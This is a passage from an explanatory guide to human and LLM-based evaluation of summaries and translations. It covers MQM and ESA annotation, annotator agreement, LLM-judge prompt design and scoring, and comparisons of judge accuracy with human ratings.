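The score depends heavily on severity. Suppose two annotators both overlook the full stop and mark the same three other spans. One calls "in May" major and gives the summary 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The other calls it minor and gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, less than half the first score. A team that finds low agreement on MQM scores should therefore compare the spans and the severities separately before retraining any annotators.

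The weights are a convention. For one of its 2026 tasks, WMT (2026) subtracts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, a ratio of four to one instead of the usual five to one. A text with five minor errors therefore scores lower than a text with one major error, whereas the two would tie under the usual weights.

Length also affects the total penalty. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a text with two major errors has a penalty of 10, and two copies of that text in a row have a penalty of 20, although the quality hasn't changed. A team comparing texts of different lengths can divide the penalty by the number of words.

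### What ESA gives up and gains

In ESA, which leaves out the error categories, annotators give an overall score from 0 to 100 while the errors they marked are still on the screen, so they can take them into account. Because they choose the score themselves, it doesn't automatically get worse as the text gets longer, and they can weigh each error by how much it matters in that text.

To compare the two protocols, Kocmi and colleagues had separate groups annotate the same English–German translations from 13 sources (12 machine translation systems and one human). The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage, so the labour for an ESA segment cost roughly a third as much. The reference ranking came from an independent set of careful MQM annotations. Each protocol put 74 of the 78 pairs of sources in the same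 order as the reference. ESA did worse when the researchers ignored the overall scores and calculated penalties from the marked spans, so the overall scores add useful information.

The evidence that ESA makes people more consistent is mixed. When the same annotators repeated the work two months later, the Pearson correlation between their old and new scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM, but Kendall's tau was higher for MQM (0.21) than for ESA (0.15). The study also covered only one language pair.

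The main drawback of ESA is that it gives developers less diagnostic information. It can show that System A makes more major errors than System B, but not that most of them are wrong dates. Someone can categorise the marked spans afterwards, which takes less work than annotating from scratch. ESA therefore suits teams that want to rank systems, but fixing a system usually requires error categories.

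### Several outputs side by side

Contrastive ESA shows annotators several outputs for the same source text at once. Annotators mark and score each output separately, so they don't have to choose the best one. If one summary has "May" and another has "March", the difference prompts the annotator to check the article. This doesn't help when every output shown contains the same mistake.

In the *Contrastive ESA* study, professional translators judged ten Japanese translations of each English text, with one to four on the screen:

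| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations of the same source together. Annotators then need 31% less time than with one translation, mainly because they read the source once for all three, and their scores are closer together. The researchers argue that finding a mistake in one translation helps people find it in another, but the error counts don't support this, since annotators marked fewer errors with three translations. Some of the time saved may come from less thorough marking, so a team that needs a complete list of errors has less reason to switch to this method than one that needs a ranking.

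Neighbouring outputs had a small effect on scores. A translation lost about half a point out of 100, on average, when it appeared beside a stronger one. Grouping outputs at random spreads this effect across systems.

WMT adopted the contrastive form for its 2026 evaluation, WMT26. The organisers planned to have people judge nearly every system and described a sampling method that gradually gives weaker systems fewer annotations. *In the Blind*, by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), who entered the competition, reports that the released data contains 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 error spans across 48 systems, excluding tutorials and attention checks. Annotators marked 49% of the spans as major and 51% as minor, and none of the spans has an error category.

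Even with this much data, the ranking depends on whether scores are averaged over segments or documents. Kanojia and colleagues found that their own entry ranked 13th of 44 systems when every segment counted equally, and 20th when every document did. Annotators saw each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could have as many as 37. Spoken texts, on which this entry did badly, made up 20% of its segments but 66% of its documents. Organisers should decide whether to give equal weight to segments or to documents before they see the results.

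### Experts and crowd workers

Crowd workers hired through an online platform cost less than professional translators, and early research on machine translation supported using them. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that this research used older, weaker systems. Almost anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but it takes more skill to notice that a fluent sentence has a slightly wrong meaning.

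Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to annotate output from leading systems in WMT's 2020 competition, as described in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, and some automatic measures did better than the crowd workers. The professionals also had a more detailed protocol and the full document to read, so expertise may explain only part of the difference. WMT has since moved towards professionals, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report using them for its 2025 evaluation in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

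More recent work separates the annotators from the protocol. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, took English–Russian translations that WMT had evaluated in 2024 and had two new groups annotate them:

| Annotators | Protocol | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
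| In-house evaluators with advanced English | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| 13 professional translators, selected by test and interview | A new one, with ten main error categories and five severity levels | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

Most of the increase in marked errors appeared without any change of protocol. The in-house evaluators didn't need a translation degree or professional experience, yet they marked five times as many errors as the original annotators. They also spent over four times as long on each segment, so the study can't separate the effects of skill and time. The extra marks don't look like random false alarms, which would have blurred the differences between systems. The scores separated the eight systems into six statistically distinct groups for the in-house evaluators and seven for the professionals, compared with two for the original annotators.

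Professional experience doesn't guarantee thorough work. For the ESA comparison, Kocmi and colleagues hired annotators experienced with MQM, who marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's own MQM annotators had marked 3.37 on the same translations. A team should judge annotators by how many known errors they find in test items, whatever their job title. For a short news summary, a careful reader with the article and enough time may be sufficient.

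### How many annotators for each text

Studies commonly have three annotators label each text and take the majority vote. If each annotator is correct 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct 90% of the time. Five annotators raise this to 94%. Averaging scores from *k* annotators divides the typical random error by the square root of *k*, so three annotators reduce an error of 15 points to about 8.7. These gains shrink when annotators make the same mistakes.

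A majority vote among annotators sometimes changes little. *FiRE* (2026) used the majority of three annotators to decide which of two translations was better, or whether they tied. In one comparison, an automatic evaluator agreed with the three individuals on 60.1%, 58.8% and 59.0% of the pairs, so using any one of them as the standard would have given much the same result.

Whether to pay for repeated annotation depends on what the scores are for. Suppose a team has money for 600 annotations of one system. It can annotate 600 texts once or 200 texts three times. If *s* is how much quality varies from text to text and *e* is an annotator's typical random error, the system's average over *n* texts with *k* annotations each has this uncertainty:

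√((s² + e²/k) / n)

With *s* and *e* both at 15 points, the uncertainty is about 0.9 points for 600 texts annotated once and 1.2 for 200 texts annotated three times. Spreading the same number of annotations over more texts is therefore better for ranking systems, but it leaves an error of 15 points on each individual text. To check an LLM judge's verdicts on single outputs, a team needs repeated annotations, at least on the texts it uses for the check.

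A ranking campaign still needs some overlap between annotators to measure agreement. In the WMT26 data, 19% of segment-system pairs have more than one annotation.

Error spans are harder to combine than scores, and a majority vote can make them worse. If one of three annotators marks "in May" and the other two overlook it, the vote removes a real error. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had an annotator review and edit existing marks from the same person, someone else or an automatic system. The second pass improved the annotations, mostly by marking errors that the first had missed.

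### Haste, leniency and other weaknesses

Annotators differ in how strict they are, and whole groups can be lenient. When Kocmi and colleagues ran ESA with two groups from different suppliers, one marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other 1.00. Leniency has little effect on a ranking if every annotator judges every system, but it matters more when a team needs an absolute figure, such as the share of summaries with no errors.

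Fatigue is hard to distinguish from practice. In the same study, ESA annotators became 0.17 seconds faster with each segment, or 17 seconds over 100 segments if the trend is steady. The researchers attribute this to learning, but tired people who read less carefully would also speed up. Organisers can compare how many planted errors annotators catch in early and late control items. If annotators get faster and still catch as many, practice is the likelier explanation. Shuffling the texts prevents any fatigue from affecting the same system every time.

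Fluent or confident writing can hide errors. In a 2018 pilot study, Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat found that clumsy translations strongly affected people's trust in a translation system, while fluent but inaccurate ones had much less effect. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that an output's assertiveness distorted how many factual errors crowd workers saw. Both effects favour LLM output, which is usually fluent and often sounds certain. Asking annotators to check each claim against the source before giving an overall score should help, because it draws their attention away from style.

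Some crowd workers also use an LLM to do the work. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers used an LLM. The sample was small, and people may be less inclined to use an LLM for marking errors than for writing. But even modest LLM use would distort a comparison between people and an LLM judge, because some of the "human" labels would come from a similar model and agreement would look too high. Organisers can forbid LLM use and block copying, although an assistant built into the browser can bypass the copying block.

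### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Annotators who disagree may have made a mistake, read an unclear rule in different ways, or hold different views about good writing. The quickest way to find out is to show each annotator the other's annotation and ask for a reason. An annotator who overlooked the missing plural in "4,000 visitor" will normally accept the correction. If two people disagree about whether "in May" is a major error, they may have been thinking of different readers, and the guidelines should specify which reader matters. But if one annotator finds a summary's tone too chatty and the other likes it, they may well keep their opinions after hearing each other's reasons.

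A single pair of conflicting labels is weak evidence that two annotators hold different views, because the same person often labels a text differently the second time. When MQM annotators repeated their work after two months, they marked an overlapping error only 29% of the time. If an annotator does hold a different view, it should show up across many texts.

When annotators disagree because someone made a mistake, an adjudicator, usually the most experienced annotator, checks the disputed mark against the source and the guidelines and records the correct label. If the disagreement comes from an unclear rule, the guidelines need a new rule, and someone has to relabel the earlier texts that it affects. The adjudicator should not know which system wrote the text, and should keep the original labels so that the team can still calculate agreement.

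When annotators differ in opinion, keeping all their labels and reporting the split is more informative than averaging. If half the readers give the chatty summary 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, the average of 3 describes nobody's opinion. Adjudication is wrong here because it replaces one reader's taste with another's. The annotators should resemble the intended readers.

A publisher may still need one standard. Kocmi and colleagues borrow a distinction between descriptive annotation, in which annotators use their personal judgment, and prescriptive annotation, in which they all apply the same rules. A publisher that wants prescriptive annotation can add "no chatty language" to the guidelines. An annotator who then leaves a chatty sentence unmarked has made a mistake, even if many readers would enjoy the sentence.

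## Setting up an LLM as a judge

An LLM judge needs much the same things as a human annotator: a description of the task, definitions, the texts and a place to record the verdict. But it can't ask what a rule means, so the prompt (the text that a program sends to the model) has to contain everything. For each output, the program goes through four steps:

1. It fills in a template with the task, the criteria, the scale and sometimes a few worked examples. It then adds the output, the source text and sometimes a reference answer.
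2. It sends the prompt to a particular version of the model. A setting called temperature controls how random the reply is. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest next word, so repeated calls give nearly the same reply.
3. The model replies with a score, a choice or a list of errors, often with reasons.
4. The program extracts the verdict and checks that it is valid, for example that a score lies on the scale.

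Sometimes a program can't read the annotation an LLM returns. Almaghout and colleagues left out between 1.1% and 7.3% of the texts in each of their three datasets because this happened with at least one of four LLMs. A team should report how many texts it drops, since the dropped texts may be unusually long or difficult.

### Scores, comparisons and checklists

Pointwise judging is convenient because a team can score a new system later without rerunning the old ones. It also needs fewer calls than pairwise judging. For ten systems, pointwise judging takes ten calls per source text, while comparing every pair takes 45. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a typical pairwise prompt, which defines the criteria, asks for a single character naming the better summary, and allows "E" for a tie. The program shuffles the order of the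 two summaries because judges can favour a summary for its position.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) tests a compromise in which the judge sees two translations of the same source but marks the errors in each separately. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 68.0% to 73.3%. GPT-5.4 gained 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing. But Gemini also found fewer of the errors that experts had marked (32.5%, down from 38.9%). Human annotators likewise marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once. Showing translations in pairs is therefore better suited to ranking them than to finding their errors.

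A program can also compute a score from comparisons. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), the judge compares a summary with synthetic examples for each score from 1 to 5, and the program combines the answers.

A reference answer helps most when the judge might not know the right answer, as with an obscure trivia question. For a summary, the article contains the facts, and a reference summary may lead the judge to penalise harmless differences from it. A judge of translations also has the source text, but Alon Lavie and colleagues concluded from WMT's 2025 competition for automatic evaluators that references still help.

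The judge can answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions instead of giving one overall score, such as "Does every date match the article?" and "Does the summary state what the council decided?" The answers show why an output lost points. In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues had an LLM write a checklist for each request and then answer it. Exact agreement with human preferences rose modestly, from 46.4% when the LLM gave a score directly to 52.2% with the checklist. However, the judge can't penalise a flaw that the checklist omits, and counting the yeses gives a wrong month the same weight as a missing detail.

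### Reasoning before the verdict

An LLM generates each word based only on the words before it, so an explanation can't influence a score that comes before it. The prompt in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) asks for two scores on the first line and the explanation below. Asking for the explanation first gives the model a chance to check the text before scoring it.

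Many newer models reason at length before answering. In the *Beyond Prompts* study, Kimi K2 found 39.4% of the major errors in a set of translations, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons first, found 59.5%. For each model, about half of the passages it marked as major errors were marked correctly. The two versions may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

Forcing a model to start its output with structured data prevents it from writing out its reasoning first, which can make the answer worse. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, noticed that models without a forced format sometimes wrote some reasoning before the answer, which could improve it. Reasoning models avoid the problem because their reasoning is separate from the formatted answer, but they produce much more text and sometimes hit the length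 limit before answering.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an influential early judge, used "chain of thought" to mean a list of evaluation steps that the LLM wrote for a given criterion. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main points, check that the summary presents them in a logical order, and assign a score. Every call included the same steps, and the judge returned only a number. With GPT-4 on a set of news summaries, adding the steps raised the Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.500 to 0.514. A person should read such steps before using them, because they can contain mistakes. One set printed in the paper specifies a scale of 1 to 10 on which 5 is the highest score.

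### G-Eval's weighted score

Liu and colleagues also noticed that judges kept giving the same whole number, often 3 out of 5, which left many texts tied. Before an LLM writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or number. G-Eval uses these probabilities to compute an average:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a score on the scale and p(sᵢ) is its probability. If the judge assigns 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the result is:

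0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1

Another summary might also have 4 as its most likely score but a weighted score of 3.8, so the method separates two texts that would otherwise tie.

The model may also give some probability to words that aren't scores, so the version of the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each score's probability by the total for all the scores. If the raw probabilities are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27, with 0.10 on other words, dividing by 0.90 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 again. Without this correction, the result would be 3.69.

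GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers asked for each score 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the frequencies. Four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would again give 4.1. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses the method, with scores from 0 to 100. Weighting probably adds less when the judge reasons before scoring, because after arguing for a 4 the model is likely to put nearly all the probability on 4.

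### Choosing a grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six datasets and included summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity. All raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in their range. For each item, they averaged the human scores and the LLM scores separately, then used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to compare the two sets of averages. Like alpha, the ICC falls when one group consistently gives higher scores.

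| Scale | Agreement among people (ICC) | Agreement among LLMs (ICC) | Agreement between people and LLMs (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall. Li and colleagues suggest that the range changes how raters calibrate their scores, but they did not test this. On the 0–10 scale, people agreed with each other slightly less and LLMs slightly more, so the human raters may account for part of the drop.

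The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small for 150 items, and it didn't hold for every task. The 0–10 scale was best for answers from the chatbot test MT-Bench, and 0–100 was best for sentence similarity. The ICC varied far more between tasks than between scales. On 0–5, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.582 for summaries. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, and it is short enough for a team to describe every point. Teams shouldn't mix scales within a project, because the same LLM's scores on different scales didn't match well on open-ended tasks, even after rescaling.

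### Getting a judge to mark errors

Two prompts from 2023 established the usual way to make an LLM mark translation errors. *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source, the translation and three fixed examples of annotated translations, but no reference translation. The same prompt worked for any language pair. AutoMQM, by Patrick Fernandes and colleagues, also combined MQM-style instructions with a few examples. Kocmi and Federmann advised caution in using GEMBA-MQM to prove that one system beats another, because it depended on a proprietary model that outsiders can't inspect.

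GEMBA-MQM asked for a plain list of errors. Newer prompts usually ask for JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. For the Elm Street summary, a judge might return:

```json
{"errors": [
  {"quote": "Elm Street library in May",
   "span": "in May",
   "reason": "The article says March.",
   "category": "incorrect fact",
   "severity": "major"},
  {"quote": "4,000 visitor last year",
   "span": "visitor",
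   "reason": "The noun should be plural.",
   "category": "grammar",
   "severity": "minor"}
]}
```

The sample has no character positions, although a program needs them to highlight an error or compute span F1. LLMs are bad at giving positions because they process text in chunks of several characters and have no direct way to count. "In May" occupies characters 62 to 67 of the summary. A judge that quotes it correctly might still report 58 to 63, which contain "ary in". When Almaghout and colleagues asked four LLMs for positions, at least 80% of the spans didn't match the text the same LLM had quoted. The researchers recovered the positions by searching for the quoted text.

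Searching for the judge's quoted error can fail in two ways. First, LLMs tend to correct what they copy, so the judge may quote "visitors" when the summary has "visitor", and an exact search finds nothing. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), a paper on finding names in historical texts, solved this with a search that tolerates one wrong character in every five. Second, the error may be a repeated word such as "the", and the search may find a different "the" from the one the judge marked. The longer "quote" field in the sample helps because the program finds that phrase first, then the error inside it. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses this method with quotes of about three to six words.

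A judge can also copy out the whole text with tags around each error, as in *SiniticMTError* (2025). Semin and colleagues found this the most consistent method across four tasks, though it costs more because the judge has to reproduce every word. With one model, Gemma 4 31B, tagging reached an F1 of 0.14 on translation errors, while asking for the errors' positions reached 0.08. They also built a tool that restricts the model's quotes to exact stretches of the input. It performed about as well as ordinary quoting and prevented failed searches for the quoted text, but it only works on models that a team runs itself.

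FACET also divides the work by error type. One call is given only the translation and checks for language errors. Another is also given the source and checks for errors of meaning, and a third is given the whole document and checks for inconsistent names. This keeps each call focused, but the developers had no human labels to test the split against. Popov and colleagues tested a similar split between errors of meaning and other errors, and F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.45. Their result may not apply to FACET, which also gives each call different text.

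Xu and colleagues build case-specific rubrics with a classifier that picks MQM categories for each translation. Another classifier estimates whether the translation is free of errors and, if so, ends the process. Otherwise the judge receives a short list of error subtypes, and a longer one if a third classifier predicts that the short list isn't enough. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, word-level F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for Chinese–English and from 0.21 to 0.33 for English–German. When the judge chose its own categories without a trained classifier, F1 was 0.30 and 0.21, so most of the gain came from the training. However, the process ended early for 5–6% of the translations that contained errors, so the judge never checked them.

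### Instructions, examples and models

*Beyond Prompts* is the most detailed comparison of these choices for translation judges. It used 600 English–Russian translations that three professionals had each annotated. The researchers varied one choice at a time, usually keeping the best option before testing the next choice, and counted any overlap between spans as a match.

GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.34 with a brief prompt and no worked examples. Adding full definitions of the categories lowered the score to 0.31, but adding short illustrations to those definitions raised it to 0.39. Definitions of categories such as "awkward style" seem to help only when illustrations show what the annotators meant.

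Complete worked examples helped more, but only if they were good. Examples from WMT's public annotations lowered F1 from 0.39 to 0.37. F1 rose to 0.45 with two examples that several experts had discussed and agreed on, chosen to cover most error types and severities. With these two examples, the brief prompt did as well as the long one. Using more than two made little difference. This may explain why Almaghout and colleagues saw no benefit from examples, though they also used other models and data.

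Part of the gain may come from the judge learning the habits of one group of annotators, since the examples followed the same guidelines as the English–Russian test labels. Adding them to the prompt raised F1 by less than 0.03 on two datasets that other people had annotated with MQM, and lowered it on three ESA datasets, where annotators mark fewer errors. A team should therefore write examples from its own guidelines and keep the example texts out of the judge's test set.

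The models also differed in what they did well:

| Judge | Experts' errors found | Marks that were correct | Pairs ranked correctly | Cost per 10,000 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 67.0% | $85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 46.9% | 65.7% | $345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 51.2% | 74.7% | $385 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.9% | 49.1% | 68.0% | $20 |
| Panel of the first three | 60.3% | 45.8% | 69.3% | $1,720 |

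GPT-5.4 found the most errors of the four single judges, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at ranking. Even the cheap Gemini 3 Flash ranked pairs slightly better than GPT-5.4. A team that wants a ranking could therefore choose the wrong judge if it compares only how many errors each one finds.

### One judge or a panel

A panel of LLM judges can combine scores by averaging them. In the grading-scale study, the average of six LLMs reached an ICC of 0.853 with the human average on the 0–5 scale, while the best single LLM, GPT-4o, reached 0.816. A panel can also combine labels by taking a majority vote or accepting only unanimous verdicts.

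Lists of errors are harder to combine, because two judges may mark the same mistake with different boundaries and severities. Popov and colleagues had another LLM call merge the lists. The panel in the table reached an F1 of 0.52 when Claude Opus 4.6 did the merging but only 0.48 when GPT-5.4 did, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.4 alone. Adding two weaker models to the panel caught more errors but also produced more false alarms, and F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.50.

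Much of this benefit doesn't require different models, since merging three runs of one model gave 0.51. The panel's advantage also didn't hold reliably on other data. On five more language pairs, its F1 was higher than the single judge's on two and lower on three. A panel costs about 20 times as much as GPT-5.4 alone, so it makes most sense when missing a serious error would do a lot of harm. On the English–Russian texts, the panel found 82% of the major errors, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4.

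### Judges trained for the task

A team can also train a model to judge, using examples of good judgments. xCOMET, for instance, was trained on human MQM annotations to predict both error spans and a score. Prometheus, which Seungone Kim and colleagues released in 2023, was trained to apply whatever rubric the prompt contains and to write feedback along with its score.

Since 2025, developers have also trained judges to reason. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the training program rewards it if the verdict matches a known answer. The model learns which kinds of reasoning lead to correct verdicts, so nobody has to write the reasoning for it. Chenxi Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge called J1 this way in 2025, using only synthetic data. On some tests, its 32-billion-parameter version beat DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model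 about 20 times larger.

Reasoning models think too long when judging easy translations. In the same year, Runzhe Zhan and colleagues addressed this by training models on synthetic reasoning that imitates how a human annotator works through a text. The training cut the amount of reasoning by a factor of about 35 and still brought the scores closer to human ones.

Training helps small models most. Xu and colleagues report that the trained system DCSQE reached an F1 of 0.29 for Chinese–English and 0.31 for English–German, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B with a simple prompt. But large general models can outperform trained ones. On the English–Russian translations, the largest version of xCOMET had an F1 of 0.24, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.31 with the old GEMBA-MQM prompt and 0.49 with the best new one.

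Trained judges also tend to do worse on languages and subjects missing from their training data, and they may need retraining if the criteria change. They suit a team that judges many similar texts or has to run the judge on its own computers. For a new task, it is easier to start with a good prompt for a strong general model.

### A rubric for one criterion

Whichever judge a team chooses, it has to put its criteria into words. A first attempt at a rubric for the accuracy of summaries might read:

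> Rate the accuracy of the summary from 0 to 5, where 0 is very poor and 5 is excellent.

The judge has to guess whether accuracy includes grammar or missing information, and how much one wrong date matters. An improved version answers these questions:

> **Criterion:** Does the article support what the summary claims?
>
> **What to ignore:** Grammar, style and missing information. Other criteria cover these.
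>
> **Steps:** List every claim in the summary. Beside each, copy the passage of the article that supports it, or write "none". Then mark the errors, and give the score last.
>
> **What counts as an error:** A claim that the article contradicts or doesn't support, including claims about causes and motives. A paraphrase with the same meaning is not an error.
>
> **Severity:** An error is major if it could mislead a reader about what happened, when, where or to whom. Otherwise it is minor.
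>
> **Score:**
> - 5: no errors
> - 4: one minor error
> - 3: two or more minor errors, but no major ones
> - 2: one major error, with or without minor ones
> - 1: two or more major errors
> - 0: the summary describes a different event from the article
>
> **Example:** The article says the library will close in March and the summary says May. This is one major error, so the score is 2.

With the vague rubric, one judge could give the Elm Street summary a 4 because most of its facts are right, and another could give it a 2 because the month is wrong. With the improved rubric, the summary scores 2, and the missing plural in "4,000 visitor" doesn't affect the score.

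## How closely LLM ratings and preferences match human ones

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) claims that a strong LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and most later studies test this claim. The paper's test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and experts, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

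For answers to the opening questions, the agreement rates were:

| Raters | All votes | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

The usually quoted agreement rates, 85% between GPT-4 and experts and 81% between experts, exclude every comparison in which either rater recorded a tie, about a third of the total. With ties included, GPT-4 and an expert gave different verdicts on one pair in three. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often than experts agreed with each other.

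A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other because individuals sometimes depart from the majority view. Suppose each expert picks the majority's favourite 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of pairs. A judge that picks the majority's favourite 94% of the time agrees with each expert on 85% of pairs. The MT-Bench figures are therefore consistent with a judge that is slightly closer to the majority view than a typical expert is.

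The result also depended on which chatbots were in the test. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six included LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training. A developer comparing two good models should expect agreement nearer 70%. GPT-4 may not have been wrong in every disagreement. When the researchers showed experts its explanations for verdicts they had disagreed with, the experts found 75% reasonable and were willing to change their own vote in 34% of cases. However, the explanations may have persuaded some experts even where GPT-4 was wrong.

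### From one test to twenty

In 2024, Anna Bavaresco and colleagues tested the same claim much more widely by having 11 LLMs label items from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 existing datasets with human labels. The labels cover properties such as grammaticality, toxicity and the quality of summaries and dialogue. The LLMs' agreement with people varied so much between datasets that an average is a poor guide to any particular task. Even the best models did well on some properties and poorly on others.

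The LLMs agreed more with non-expert annotators than with experts. They also agreed more with people on human-written text than on machine-written text, although most LLM judges are used on machine-written text. The expertise finding is harder to interpret because researchers tend to hire experts for difficult tasks. If LLMs agree less with doctors than with crowd workers, the cause may be that medical questions are harder, not that doctors have higher standards. Separating these explanations would require experts and non-experts to label the same items.

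### Scores for whole translations

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic raters with people on 16 language pairs. Twelve of the raters were general-purpose LLMs given a short ESA-style prompt without worked examples or a reference translation.

At system level, the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy. It takes the translation systems two at a time and rewards a rater for favouring the same system as the human scores do, with similar statistical confidence. At item level, they took two translations of the same text and counted how often the automatic rater reached the human verdict of better, worse or tied. These are averages for the 14 language pairs with references:

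| Automatic rater | How it works | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM with a simple prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model (o3) that also sees the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM with a simple prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts letter sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
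| COMET-22 | Smaller model trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Control that sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLMs were best at ranking translation systems, but older metrics that rely on a reference translation were best at scoring individual translations. GPT-4.1 even did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which can't measure accuracy because it doesn't use the source text.

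Ties probably explain much of the LLMs' weakness at item level. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the human scores tie, and its result of 0.193 means that this happens in about 19% of pairs. A rater that never tied and ordered every pair at random would be right on half of the other 81%, and would score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that, although its system ranking shows that its scores contain information about quality. Most likely, it often gave two translations the same score when the human annotator did not. The organisers' method can turn small score differences into ties, but it can't break a tie. Averaging over many texts makes this problem less visible at system level. A team that needs item-level scores may therefore benefit from finer scores, such as G-Eval's weighted ones.

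Lavie and colleagues were surprised that the older measures did so well, because trained measures had done better in recent years. They suggest several possible causes. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts, and each language pair had fewer texts because each text was a paragraph. The languages and translation quality also varied more than before.

The organisers' follow-up checks didn't settle the question. Switching to a simpler system-level measure hardly changed the results. Some translation systems are trained to score well on automatic measures such as COMET, which may then overrate them. When the organisers removed those systems, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at system level, still below chrF's 0.786. Reference quality mattered more. On language pairs with poor references, chrF's system-level accuracy was 0.15 lower than on pairs with good ones, while GPT-4.1's was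 only 0.03 lower, so a team without good references can't rely on the older measures' item-level lead.

The human scores also warrant caution for two reasons. The main results use only one annotator's score for each translation, because the second set of scores arrived too late for a full analysis. People also annotated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most according to chrF. This selection may have favoured chrF.

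### Rules, expertise and taste

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot's reply breaks specific rules, which is less vague than judging its overall quality. Its nine rules prohibit behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent, such as inventing a personal life or flattering the user. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checks one reply against one rule at a time and outputs yes or no.

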